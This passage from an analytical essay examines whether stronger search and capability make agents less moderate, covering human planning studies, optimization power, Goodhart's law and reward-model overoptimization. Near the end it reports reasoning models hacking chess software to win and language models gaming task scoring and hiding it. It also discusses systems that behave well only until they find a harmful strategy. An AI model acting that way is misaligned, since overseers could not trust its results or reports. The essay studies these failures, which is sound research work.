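Mini and colleagues looked at 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction from three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The distances were:

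- from the cheese to the corner in a straight line
- from the split to the cheese in steps
- from the split to the cheese in a straight line

An agent that always wanted both the cheese and the corner, and disliked walking, would also be influenced by distance, but it should care about the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This suggests that seeing cheese nearby activated the pull toward it, much as the sight of a bowl activates the first candy rule. The pattern mostly held in more than a dozen other networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

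The researchers also looked inside the network. About halfway through its calculations, 11 of its 128 channels (grids of numbers that roughly correspond to a map of the maze) tracked where the cheese was. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

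Raising a single number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a chosen place, though some places worked better than others. Subtracting the pattern of activity caused by the cheese's presence weakened the pull of the cheese, but adding the same pattern did not strengthen it. Adding a different pattern strengthened the pull of the corner, and this did not interfere with weakening the pull of the cheese. The two pulls therefore seem to be at least partly separate inside the network.

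The study shows that training can produce a system whose goals depend on its situation, but not that having two goals made the network moderate. In any one maze it pursued either the cheese or the corner, and nothing made it limit that pursuit for the sake of the other goal. The three distances also failed to predict about one choice in six. And we can infer little from a maze-solving network about the far larger systems of 2026, which learn from a much wider range of tasks.

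### Whether more capability would preserve this mechanism

Situational motives can protect a person from pushing a goal to extremes in a way that competing values can't. In the previous section, a woman who became 200 times more productive stopped seeing her friends because she compared every evening with what she could have earned in it. If her wish for money were active only during her eight hours at work, she would earn 200 times as much in those hours and still go to dinner, because she wouldn't make the comparison there.

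This protection should last if she becomes more capable by improving her learned responses. With more experience, she might negotiate without effort and spot a bad contract at a glance, but she would still use those skills only at the office. Millidge expects agents of this kind to stay close to their past behaviour as they improve, whereas a direct optimizer with enough computing power could move arbitrarily far from its past behaviour.

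More direct search would weaken the protection, because a plan she makes in one situation can change which situations she meets later. At her desk, thinking about money, she might now compare ten thousand careers instead of the five she used to think of. Some of the best-paid would take her to an oil rig or fill her evenings with clients. In such a job, she would have few of the dinners with friends that activate her other motives.

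She might still turn the job down. In the candy example, a rule activated when she considered a plan that could lead to candy while she was hungry and low on sugar. If the thought of leaving her friends can likewise activate her fondness for them, that fondness will count against the job even while she is at her desk. This protects her friendships only if she foresees the loss and is moved by the prospect. Better search would probably help her foresee it, but it would also turn up jobs that would affect her friendships gradually or in ways that are hard to imagine.

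It is unclear whether people get better at searching ahead or at recognizing patterns as they become more skilled. Kuperwajs and colleagues report strong evidence that better players look further ahead in four-in-a-row, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Researchers still disagree about chess. In some experiments, time pressure and counting backwards hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that experts rely more on search. Other researchers have found no difference in how experts and novices search, and attribute experts' advantage to better recognition of familiar patterns. One proposal is that players first become experts through better search and then become grandmasters through better pattern recognition.

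Practice can also make planning easier. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015), people played the two-step game while remembering which of two numbers was larger in value and which was printed larger. In 22 people new to the game, this distraction lowered the weight on planning by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, in line with what Otto and colleagues had found. Another 23 people practised the game for two days without the distraction. When it was added on the third day, it had no detectable effect on how much they planned.

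Economides and colleagues offer several explanations, two of which have opposite implications for moderation. The calculations may have become more efficient, so that people could search without much effort. In that case, practice removes one of the limits that keep people from planning all the time. Or people may have done the planning at the end of each round and stored the answer, which would make their next choice a learned response. Even a practised planner would then act largely from what she has already worked out, and her responses may remain tied to the situations in which she learned them.

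## Limits on human search, time and self-change

A woman who has compared five careers and has thirty working years left is unlikely to find the one path in a million that would make her the richest person on earth. On the weak-optimization reading, everyone is in roughly her position, because people overlook most of their options, plan only a few steps ahead and die within about a century. They can also barely change their own motives, and others resist them when they go too far. In the strongest form of this reading, someone who escapes one of these limits still faces the others. An heiress has enough money, but she still has only so many years and still gets lonely.

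Evolutionary history also gives a reason to think that human abilities are modest. If a much less capable species could have built a technological civilization, it would probably have done so before us. A reader of *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about AI alignment, quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of humans as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". This suggests that much stronger minds are possible, but leaves open whether a person would behave worse if she had one.

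### Counting search in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a measure that helps show how tight these limits are. Picking the best of 1,000 options is about 10 bits of optimization power, because log₂ 1,000 is about 9.97.

| Options compared | Bits from picking the best |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 |

Doubling the number of options searched adds only one bit of optimization. An adviser who shows ten thousand careers to a woman who had thought of five therefore gives her about 11 more bits. To reach 50 bits by checking options one at a time, she would need to check about a quadrillion, which would take some 36 million years at one per second.

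Skilled people do much better than this because they don't check options one at a time. Yudkowsky points out that someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion tries to match a Shakespeare play. Picking the best of a trillion options takes about 40 bits of optimization, so Shakespeare exerted far more than that without comparing a trillion drafts.

Bits therefore measure how rare a result is, and are a poor measure of the effort behind it. One reader of the essay admitted confusing power with effort for years. Effort depends on how a particular mind searches, so a problem that exhausts one mind may be trivial for another. In a separate discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, a commenter said Yudkowsky's measure had little practical use. The reply was that it already accounts for resources such as computing time.

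The number of bits also depends on what we compare the result with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review, includes a default, which is what we would expect if the agent did nothing. An accountant's life in a rich country is extremely good compared with a random life from all of human history, but she was born into most of that advantage. Her life might be worth one bit if we compare it with her classmates' lives instead.

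### Few options and good-enough choices

In the 1950s, the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon developed the theory of bounded rationality, which underlies this part of the weak-optimization reading. It holds that people make sensible choices within tight limits on what they know and can work out. Current research on planning starts from a similar premise. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* calls it "simply intractable" to evaluate every possible course of action in real settings.

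Simon proposed that people are satisficers, who look at options one by one and take the first that is good enough. He added that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when good options are scarce.

A simple model shows how far standards could rise. Suppose the jobs open to a woman range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and investigating each one costs her c. She accepts the first job above a threshold, r. A new job beats r with probability 1 − r, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − r)/2 on average. Another look is therefore worth (1 − r)²/2, and she should set r so that this equals c:

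r = 1 − √(2c)

On average, she will investigate 1/(1 − r) jobs before one qualifies.

| Cost per job, c | Threshold, r | Jobs investigated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.001 |

Simon didn't think people could calculate the best threshold, because they lack the knowledge to do so. Still, the model shows that settling for a good-enough job can be a response to the cost of looking. As that cost falls, the woman becomes choosier and spends less on the search.

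Considering more options makes a person more likely to find an extreme one, but not certain to choose it. Suppose one career in 1,000 would make her very rich and leave her no time for anyone. She has about a 0.5% chance of finding such a career if she considers five, and is almost certain to find one if she considers 10,000. Whether she then takes it depends on whether she prefers a lopsided life or a balanced one.

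The best measurements of how little people search come from games. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all new to the players. In one experiment, 238 participants read the rules, looked at an empty board and judged how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player.

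The model that best matched people's judgments simulates about six quick games and looks only one step ahead at each move. It explained 81% of the variation between games in people's average judgments, close to the maximum possible given the noise in the data. A model that looked about five steps ahead explained 65%, and one that played at random explained 47%.

The shallow search worked fairly well. For the 78 games where Collins and colleagues could calculate the result of perfect play, it explained 62% of the variation in people's judgments. The one-step model evaluated about 500 times fewer positions than the deeper one. So people seem to reach reasonable answers about new things with very little thought.

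The figure of six is an estimate from the model, which best fit the spread of people's answers with five to seven imagined games. Because it counts imagined games, it is at most a rough guide to how many jobs or cities someone considers before choosing one.

### Planning only a few steps ahead

People can't reach some goals by taking the best-looking step each time. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes puzzles in which people traced a path on their phones, collecting every gem without crossing the same point twice. Always moving to the nearest gem solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, where people had to plan up to eight gems ahead.

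Getting very rich is often like the harder puzzles. A woman who always takes the best-paid job on offer will never spend six unpaid years building a company. If she has ten choices at each of six steps, there are a million possible plans, and picking the best one takes about 20 bits of optimization. If she looks only one step ahead, she compares ten options, which is about 3.3 bits. Shallow planning therefore keeps her from extremes that take many unattractive steps to reach.

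According to *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, Simon and his colleagues helped found the study of how people look ahead in chess. A player thinks of a move, imagines her opponent's reply and her own answer to it, and judges the resulting position. But chess is so complicated that it is hard to estimate how far ahead anyone looks.

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used four-in-a-row, the tic-tac-toe variant mentioned earlier. The game is simpler than chess, but its 4-by-9 board still allows about 12 quadrillion positions, far too many for anyone to check.

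They fitted a model of search to each person's moves. It explores the most promising continuations first, drops poor ones early and sometimes overlooks part of the board. It correctly predicted about 41% of moves in games it had not been fitted to and, to some extent, how long people would think and where they would look. The model's planning depth is the length of the best line of play it has found, counting both players' moves.

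In the model's best fits, people planned 4 to 6 moves ahead, two or three of them their own. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that this is more than people reported and more than earlier studies found. The later moves in the plan are vague, and the model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. When the researchers added a rule to stop the search at that point, the estimated depth fell.

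The changes in planning depth are more reliable than its exact value. Thirty people played over five sessions, and their depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all. They also overlooked less, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the rating scale used in chess. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and better attention for 46. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 people who played the game on their phones.

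Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. More thinking time counts as a capability gain here. With more time, people planned further ahead but didn't play detectably better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

Practice and time help people plan a little further ahead, and computers that plan for them could help much more. Shallow planning can restrain people, but it can also lead them to excess. Someone who borrows to gamble, or accepts each drink without thinking of the next, overdoes it because she doesn't look far enough ahead.

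### Short lives and other people's resistance

A short life limits how far anyone can push a slow process. If a woman invests $10,000 at 5% a year after inflation, she will have about $70,000 after 40 years, but she would have about $173 million after 200. A life that long would also let her spend decades on a plan with no early reward, or train for a fifth profession.

A much longer life could make her more moderate in other ways, because her goals compete for time. With 30 years left, she may have to choose between building a company and raising children, while 300 years would let her do one after the other. Nobody has lived long enough to show which effect would be stronger.

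Other people also resist anyone who pushes a goal too far. If the woman tries to buy all the farmland in her region, the remaining owners will raise their prices as she buys more, rivals will bid against her, and the government may step in. This resistance can keep her behaviour moderate even if her ambition has no limit. It may be one reason universities and churches that have held property for centuries don't own everything around them.

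To escape this limit, she would need an advantage over the people resisting her, such as control of the courts or the ability to think faster than they can follow. If she became ten times cleverer but her rivals and regulators did too, she might get no further than before. The limits on search and lifespan are different, because they would loosen for her even if everyone else gained as much.

### Motives that people can hardly edit

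People can influence their motives only slowly and clumsily. A founder who wants her company to grow can drink coffee to stay awake, avoid her friends until she misses them less, or move to a city where everyone works late. She will still get tired every night and probably still get lonely, and these needs will keep interrupting her work however much she wants to continue.

A drug or brain implant that removed motives such as loneliness would remove this limit too, and *Technology will destroy human nature* suggests that small edits could make larger ones more appealing. But the inability to edit her motives restrains a person only if she would edit them given the chance. If she is glad that she misses her friends, she wouldn't take a drug to stop it, and her balance comes from what she values. If she considers loneliness a nuisance that takes up two evenings a week, the lack of such a drug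 may be all that keeps her seeing her friends.

### Caring about friends as a saving of effort

Eli Tyre, one of the two people in the dialogue on human ratings, argued that even kindness may result partly from limited brainpower. He suggested that people would lie and calculate their own advantage more if they had the mental capacity. Both take a lot of mental effort, and other people can catch someone who does them badly, so actually caring about one's friends can work about as well as constant calculation.

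Suppose a woman helps her friends whenever they need it and gains 10 units of practical benefit a year, in returned favours and trust. If she worked out which favours would benefit her and made excuses for the rest, she could gain 11. But the calculation would use up time and attention worth 3 units, and she would have a 10% chance of being found out and losing 20 units, an expected loss of 2.

| Her abilities | Caring | Calculating |
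|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 | 11 − 3 − 2 = 6 |
| Calculation costs nothing | 10 | 11 − 2 = 9 |
| Calculation costs nothing and nobody can catch her | 10 | 11 |

In this example, effortless calculation isn't enough for her to benefit from being selfish. She also has to outwit her friends, which is harder if they have become cleverer too.

The argument has two versions, and readers of the dialogue disagreed at first about which one Tyre meant. In the first, people alive today would become more calculating if someone gave them more computing capacity. One reader initially took Tyre to mean this and thought it a strong claim that might be true of some people. In the second, people would care less about their friends if humans had evolved with that capacity. The same reader found this version plausible, and another said they had understood the argument this way.

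Only the first version applies directly to a gain in capability, and it is the weaker of the two. The table lists practical benefits but omits the woman's affection for her friends. She didn't become fond of them to save effort, so she has no obvious reason to stop caring about them when things take less effort. She might use a better mind to work out what would help them most.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes human wants such as food and community as the results of calculations that evolution carried out in advance. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later, whereas real children just dislike the pain. A cleverer child could do the longer calculation, but it would still want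 to avoid the pain, and being able to calculate further would not make it want to spread its genes.

The first version may still be true of people who are kind mostly as a strategy. A salesman who is honest because he couldn't keep track of lies would probably lie more if he had a perfect memory. We can't tell from the argument how many people are like him.

The second version concerns where human values came from. One commenter compared it to the view that these values grew out of particular computing limits and repeated dealings with the same people, and that religion and philosophy later added a good deal of chance. The reader who found it plausible noted that much depends on whether extra brainpower helps liars more than it helps the people trying to catch them.

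According to Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, smarter primates are better at cheating, and our closest relatives rarely live in groups of more than a hundred, while baboon groups may reach a couple of hundred. That fits Tyre's argument, but humans are the cleverest primates and cooperate on a far larger scale, so more intelligence doesn't always mean less cooperation.

Caring may have a different origin. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, so imagining someone else's pain made them wince. On this account, sympathy began as a side effect of understanding other people, whether or not it reduced how much anyone had to calculate.

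Tyre expected this sort of kindness to be less common in AI systems, which can have much more computing capacity than a brain, but he was unsure. Some problems will take too much computation to solve in full at any level of capacity, so even a very large mind might rely on simple values for those. He also thought such a mind might instead choose the right amount of calculation for each situation. Seeing what GPT-4 could do had made him less confident in general arguments about what advanced AI must be like.

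### Good behaviour that depends on a mistake

Hubinger and colleagues call a system "suboptimality aligned" if its goal is wrong but some defect in how it pursues that goal leads it to do what its trainers want. The defect might be too little computing power, missing information or bad reasoning.

They give the example of a cleaning robot that wants to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. It mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans well and scores highly in training. If it later learns that the dirt still exists, it will have no reason to keep cleaning.

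In a second and perhaps more realistic case, the system can reach its goal in a simple way that suits its trainers or a complicated way that doesn't. At first it has found only the simple way, so it behaves well until it has run long enough to find the complicated one. Suboptimality alignment covers only systems whose mistakes make them useful, so it excludes a system that has the right goal but makes harmful mistakes.

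Some people fit this description. A shopkeeper who wants only money may be honest because she believes that cheats always get caught. Her parents may have taught her this because it made her behave well, just as training favoured the robot's mistake about dirt. If she learns that most cheats escape, she may start to cheat. The second case is like that of a financier who serves his clients well until he thinks of a clever fraud.

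The term applies less well to human moderation in general. It covers the limits on options and planning, which limit how a person looks for what she wants. It doesn't cover a short life or the resistance of other people, which would hold back even someone who reasoned perfectly. And some mistakes, such as the overearning in the chocolate and joke experiments, make people less moderate.

Birth control may be an example on a larger scale. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a process that selected people for passing on their genes, and mention the decision not to have children as a possible case in which people achieve their own goals but don't pass on their genes. For most of history, people who wanted sex usually had children as well. Reliable contraception then let them have sex without having children, much like the robot that discovers a second strategy.

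But this is a change in how well people serve evolution's goal, which few of them ever shared. A couple who use contraception may do it to make room for work, friends and the children they already have. As people became more capable, their behaviour diverged from evolution's goal but became no less moderate. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an analogy and don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

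### How much search is too much?

One reply to the weak-optimization reading is that people already search very hard in science and engineering. A chemist who tests a million compounds and picks the most effective has applied about 20 bits of optimization to that choice. She may then go home, cook dinner and help her son with his homework. Being able to search this hard hasn't made her want to give up everything else for a better compound.

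Defenders of the reading can answer that she searched through compounds for a narrow goal her employer chose, not through a million possible lives for the one that best served her strongest wish. Her evenings show that a person can use strong search in one part of her life without applying it to the rest, which is reassuring as long as she keeps that part separate.

Status is a harder case for both explanations. Tyre was struck by how well people pursue it in settings their ancestors never knew, such as modern careers, where they win prestige by local standards. They are searching skillfully for something many people want for themselves. Some neglect their families for it and others don't, so neither explanation fits everyone.

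A second objection is that calling people "weak" explains little until someone says how much search would be too much. Without that threshold, a defender can say that anyone who stays moderate was too weak to do otherwise, whether a clerk, a president or a billionaire. The two sides may also have different amounts of search in mind. One reader of Tyre's dialogue had the impression that Turner and his associates were imagining much weaker optimization than their critics were.

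Measuring optimization power in bits makes the claim more definite. Suppose we rank all the lives open to a woman by her own preferences, and the top one in a million are ruinous because they sacrifice everything but wealth. With 10 bits of optimization power, she reaches the top thousandth. If she is equally likely to land anywhere in it, her chance of a ruinous life is about one in a thousand. With 20 bits, she is almost certain to get one. If ruinous lives make up only the top 1 in 2⁶⁰, she is very unlikely to reach them even with 20 bits. And if the lives at the top are balanced, as the plural-values reading holds, no amount of search would lead her to a ruinous one.

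To use this test, someone defending the weak-optimization reading would need to estimate how common the ruinous lives are and how high they rank. In experiments, researchers can search harder for ways to meet a simple, imperfect goal and measure when the results get worse, but nobody seems to have a comparable estimate for a human life.

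## What stronger search does to an imperfect goal

Comparing more options can't hurt a person who judges every option correctly, since she can ignore the extra ones. But if she makes mistakes, a longer list will also contain more options that look better than they are, and beyond some point she may choose worse the more she compares. On the weak-optimization reading, people stay moderate partly because they stop comparing well before that point.

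### A raffle with too many prizes

An example from the debate over shard theory shows how this can happen. A woman wins a raffle and can take one prize. One prize is a book worth 10 to her, and the others are widgets worth 1 each. She has to estimate these values, and her errors follow a bell curve and average zero. Their standard deviation is 1 for the book, because she knows a lot about books, and 4 for each widget, because she knows little about widgets.

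If there were only one widget, she would prefer it to the book about 1.5% of the time. But she takes whichever prize looks best, and the largest error grows with the number of widgets. She overestimates the most overrated of 10 widgets by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, so it seems worth 1 + 4 × 1.54, or about 7.

| Widgets | Apparent value of the best-looking widget | Chance she takes a widget | Average true value of her prize |
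|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 13% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 11 | 68% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 14 | over 99% | 1.0 |

This is the optimizer's curse, which came up earlier with the AI system that wants diamonds. Each of her estimates is unbiased, but she loses out because she picks the widget with the highest estimate, which is usually one she has badly overrated.

The result depends on her judging widgets much less accurately than the book. If her error for widgets also had a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 would seem worth about 4.2, and she would almost never take it.

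She could also discount her estimates to allow for error, but this works only if her beliefs about widgets in general are roughly right. Suppose she believes that the true values of widgets vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of her error is then 16 times the variance of the true values, so she should count only a seventeenth of any apparent surplus over 1. A widget that seems worth 14 is then worth about 1 + 13/17, or 1.8, and she keeps the book. But if she wrongly believes that the standard deviation is 12, she will count nine tenths of the surplus, value the widget at 12.7 and take it.

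### When a familiar pattern breaks down

The errors in the raffle are random. A proxy can also fail more systematically, by matching the goal in familiar cases but not in rare ones that only a wide search reaches. Researchers call this *extremal Goodhart* and the loss from random error *regressional Goodhart*.

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) gave the example of smiles. Normally, a smile on a human-looking face is a sign that someone is happy. In a world with far more lifelike dolls than people, you couldn't judge how happy people were by counting smiles. An agent that wanted to maximize smiles and could only tell jokes would make people happier, but one that controlled every factory on earth might make smiling dolls instead.

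The same can happen with careers. Suppose a woman wants a good life and uses salary as her proxy. Salary may guide her well, except with the rare career from the previous section that would make her very rich and leave her no time for anyone. If she searches widely enough to find that career, it will be near the top of her list because it pays so well.

A wide search does no harm here if the exceptional career pays badly, because it then ranks too low for her to choose, or if she looks at what the job would involve before she accepts. The search is dangerous when exceptions score better than the good options and the choice depends on the score alone.

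### Goals that leave out something valued

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. The model describes the world as a list of features, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty, each with a lowest possible level. The true value of the world depends on all the features, but the proxy counts only some of them. Raising any feature uses up limited resources.

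Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an agent's efforts settle at the proxy's maximum, every feature the proxy omits will be at its lowest level. If the proxy counts only happiness and some beauty is left, the agent could give up a little beauty and use the freed resources to produce more happiness. The proxy therefore hasn't reached its maximum.

In Neth's example, a world with happiness x and beauty y has a true value of x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. The best possible world has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. The table shows one route an agent might take if it started with 3 of each and cared only about happiness.

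| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty traded for happiness | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| More beauty traded | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, the agent improves the world by putting spare resources to use. Later it makes worse and worse trades, and in the last one it gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness.

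An agent that undervalued beauty without ignoring it would do less damage. If it gave beauty half its proper weight, it would stop at 3.74 units of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, for a true value of 6.47. At a tenth of the proper weight, the true value would be 5.05. This is relevant to the claim that value is fragile, because in this example full optimization with somewhat wrong weights loses little true value compared with leaving something out, which loses a great deal.

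Omitting a feature doesn't always make things worse. If the agent starts with 2 units of each, true value still rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which true value would fall below any given level, but this happens only if the omitted feature can drop low enough. Neth objects that it may not be able to, as in this example, where beauty can't go below zero. He also objects that the condition excludes every scale of value that has a minimum, although maximizing a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

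Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is now above its lowest level and every possible world with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy must then leave the world worse than it was at the start. The condition holds for the agent that starts with 3 units of each but not for the one that starts with 2.

Many people's lives probably meet this condition too. A woman with close friends may think that no salary could make a friendless life better than the one she has. If she maximized a score that left out her friends, and seeing them always used up time or money that could raise the score, she would end up worse off by her own standards. Neth's result covers only where the process ends, so it can't be used to predict how soon that would happen.

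The model also assumes that improving any feature uses up resources. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* complained that this leaves no room for improvements that require no sacrifice, such as sleeping in a bed instead of on the floor, or for deals that help both sides. The objection matters for people because many of the things they value support one another. A woman who cared only about her income would still sleep, since she would earn less if she were exhausted, and she might keep some friends because they bring her clients. Under the theorem, she risks losing only what she could give up without lowering her income, and she would keep the rest in whatever form served that income.

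### Why rare, large errors matter

The harm from random error depends on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write each option's score as U = V + X, where V is the option's true value and X is the error, and compare light-tailed with heavy-tailed errors. Light-tailed errors become rare very quickly as they get larger. On a bell curve, for example, fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. Heavy-tailed errors become rare more slowly, as large gains and losses on financial markets do.

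Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an option scores 10, most likely half of that is true value and half is error, so the option is worth 5 on average. An option that scores 100 is worth 50 on average.

Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and exceeds a large number x in about one of every x² options. An error above 10 then occurs about once in 100 options, while a true value above 10 occurs less than once in a billion billion. So a score of 10 is almost certainly due to error, and a score of 100 even more so. Searching for higher scores therefore turns up options with larger errors but no more true value.

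Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results for errors that are independent of true value. If the error is light-tailed enough and true value has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher scores raises the average true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value is sufficiently less heavy-tailed, the average true value ends up the same as if options were picked at random. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

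Some readers thought the name was too strong because an outcome no worse than a random choice is hardly a catastrophe. One reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the term for an AI system losing one skill when it learns another. Another was that a random choice by a very powerful agent might be terrible. When errors are independent of value, selecting for a high score can't do worse on average than selecting at random, so these theorems describe wasted search and don't by themselves predict harm.

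### Small changes and huge scores

Kwa and colleagues studied a common way of training language models. Developers build a *reward model*, a system trained on people's judgments to predict which answers they will prefer, and then train the language model to get high scores from it. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers often penalize the language model for behaving very differently from the model they started with. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more.

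The penalty may not help if the errors are heavy-tailed. The errors above exceed x once in x² answers, so about one in a trillion of the original model's answers is overrated by more than a million. If training raises that rate to one in a thousand, the average score rises by at least about 1,000, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.001 × ln(0.001 ÷ 10⁻¹²), or 0.02. Letting the original model write two answers and keeping the better one would produce a KL divergence about ten times as large.

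Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, there is always some system whose average score is as high as we like and whose KL divergence from the original system is as close to zero as we like. When the true value is light-tailed, such a system is hardly more useful than the original. They don't claim that training will find it, and think it more likely that both score and divergence will grow. A later comment on the essay cites a 2025 proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that a different measure of distance limits the gap between score and value, but adds that this measure allows only modest departures from the original system.

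### Errors that depend on what is being judged

The theorems that guarantee good results assume that the error is independent of the true value. The reviewer who gave the example of smiles found this implausible, because proxies usually fail in particular kinds of situation. For example, an expert who judges ordinary research proposals well may be unable to judge one written with superhuman skill to manipulate her. Thomas and Kwa agreed that independence was a strong assumption. They said they had set out to study only regressional Goodhart, and that extremal Goodhart was probably more important overall.

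Relaxing the assumption even slightly can reverse the good result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Options with values between −1 and 1 are scored with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2, and the rest are scored without error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero for every option. But an option in the middle range can score about 10 with a five-standard-deviation error, while an option outside it must have a true value ten standard deviations above the mean. Almost all the highest scores therefore go to options in the middle range, and the average true value of the selected options never exceeds 1.

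If the same error applied to every option, an option that scored 100 would be worth 20 on average. Judging the best options more accurately has therefore made the search worse, because those options no longer get the lucky errors that would put them at the top.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) covers two cases in which the goal and the error are not independent. In the first, both follow bell curves. The goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger, whatever the correlation between them, as long as the goal varies more than the error.

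In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. The goal averages 1 without selection, but its average falls toward zero, the lowest possible value, as an agent selects for higher scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law. Strangely, the goal falls faster when very large errors are rarer. In one version it falls roughly as 1/m², where m is the minimum score the agent accepts, and in a version with a lighter tail, as 1/m³. The link between error and goal can therefore matter as much as the frequency of large errors.

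### Experiments that varied the strength of search

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how well a goal is met as a system searches harder for a high score on a proxy for it. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the true goal and trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized GPT-3-family language models for high scores from a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

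They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the language model itself. Both times, the true score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the true score, R, measured from its starting level:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

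reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the search helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gains. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the slope of the true score is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the formula implies that it would return to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out.

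Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. In their experiments, larger reward models and more training data led to higher true scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

They also compared language models of two sizes, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion adjustable numbers. The larger model wrote better answers before optimization and gained less from it, but it didn't exploit the proxy's errors more when the amount of optimization was the same. Its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy score and its true score was about the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are much weaker than those of 2026.

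The fall in the true score is hard to explain with independent, light-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues note that simple random noise would slow the rise in true score but never reverse it. Kwa and colleagues later scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They therefore suspect that the errors in the earlier experiment depended on the true value, so that the answers with the most inflated proxy scores were also bad ones. They couldn't rule out heavy tails, because they had searched only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

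More recent evidence comes from systems that reason before they act. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to win against a chess program. After inferring that their opponent was too strong to beat with legal moves, the models often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win. In an older case, a system playing a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. That system found its trick by trial and error, whereas the chess models looked for one after judging that honest play would fail. Neth also cites work from 2025 in which language models exploited the scoring of coding and problem-solving tasks and hid that they had done so.

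These cases show that much stronger models still exploit imperfect goals, and can do so deliberately. They don't provide a curve like the one from 2022, so we can't tell from them how quickly the problem grows with capability.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find the point where a proxy breaks down before reaching it, because that would require a precise statement of the true goal. They conclude that developers need a firm limit on how far they optimize general-purpose systems. The 2022 experiment partly supports them. The researchers could predict the curve, but only because they had a true score to measure. Maier and colleagues' claim that severe failure is a "plausible default" is more speculative, since the theorems they rely on cover only a few kinds of distribution.

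### What applies to people

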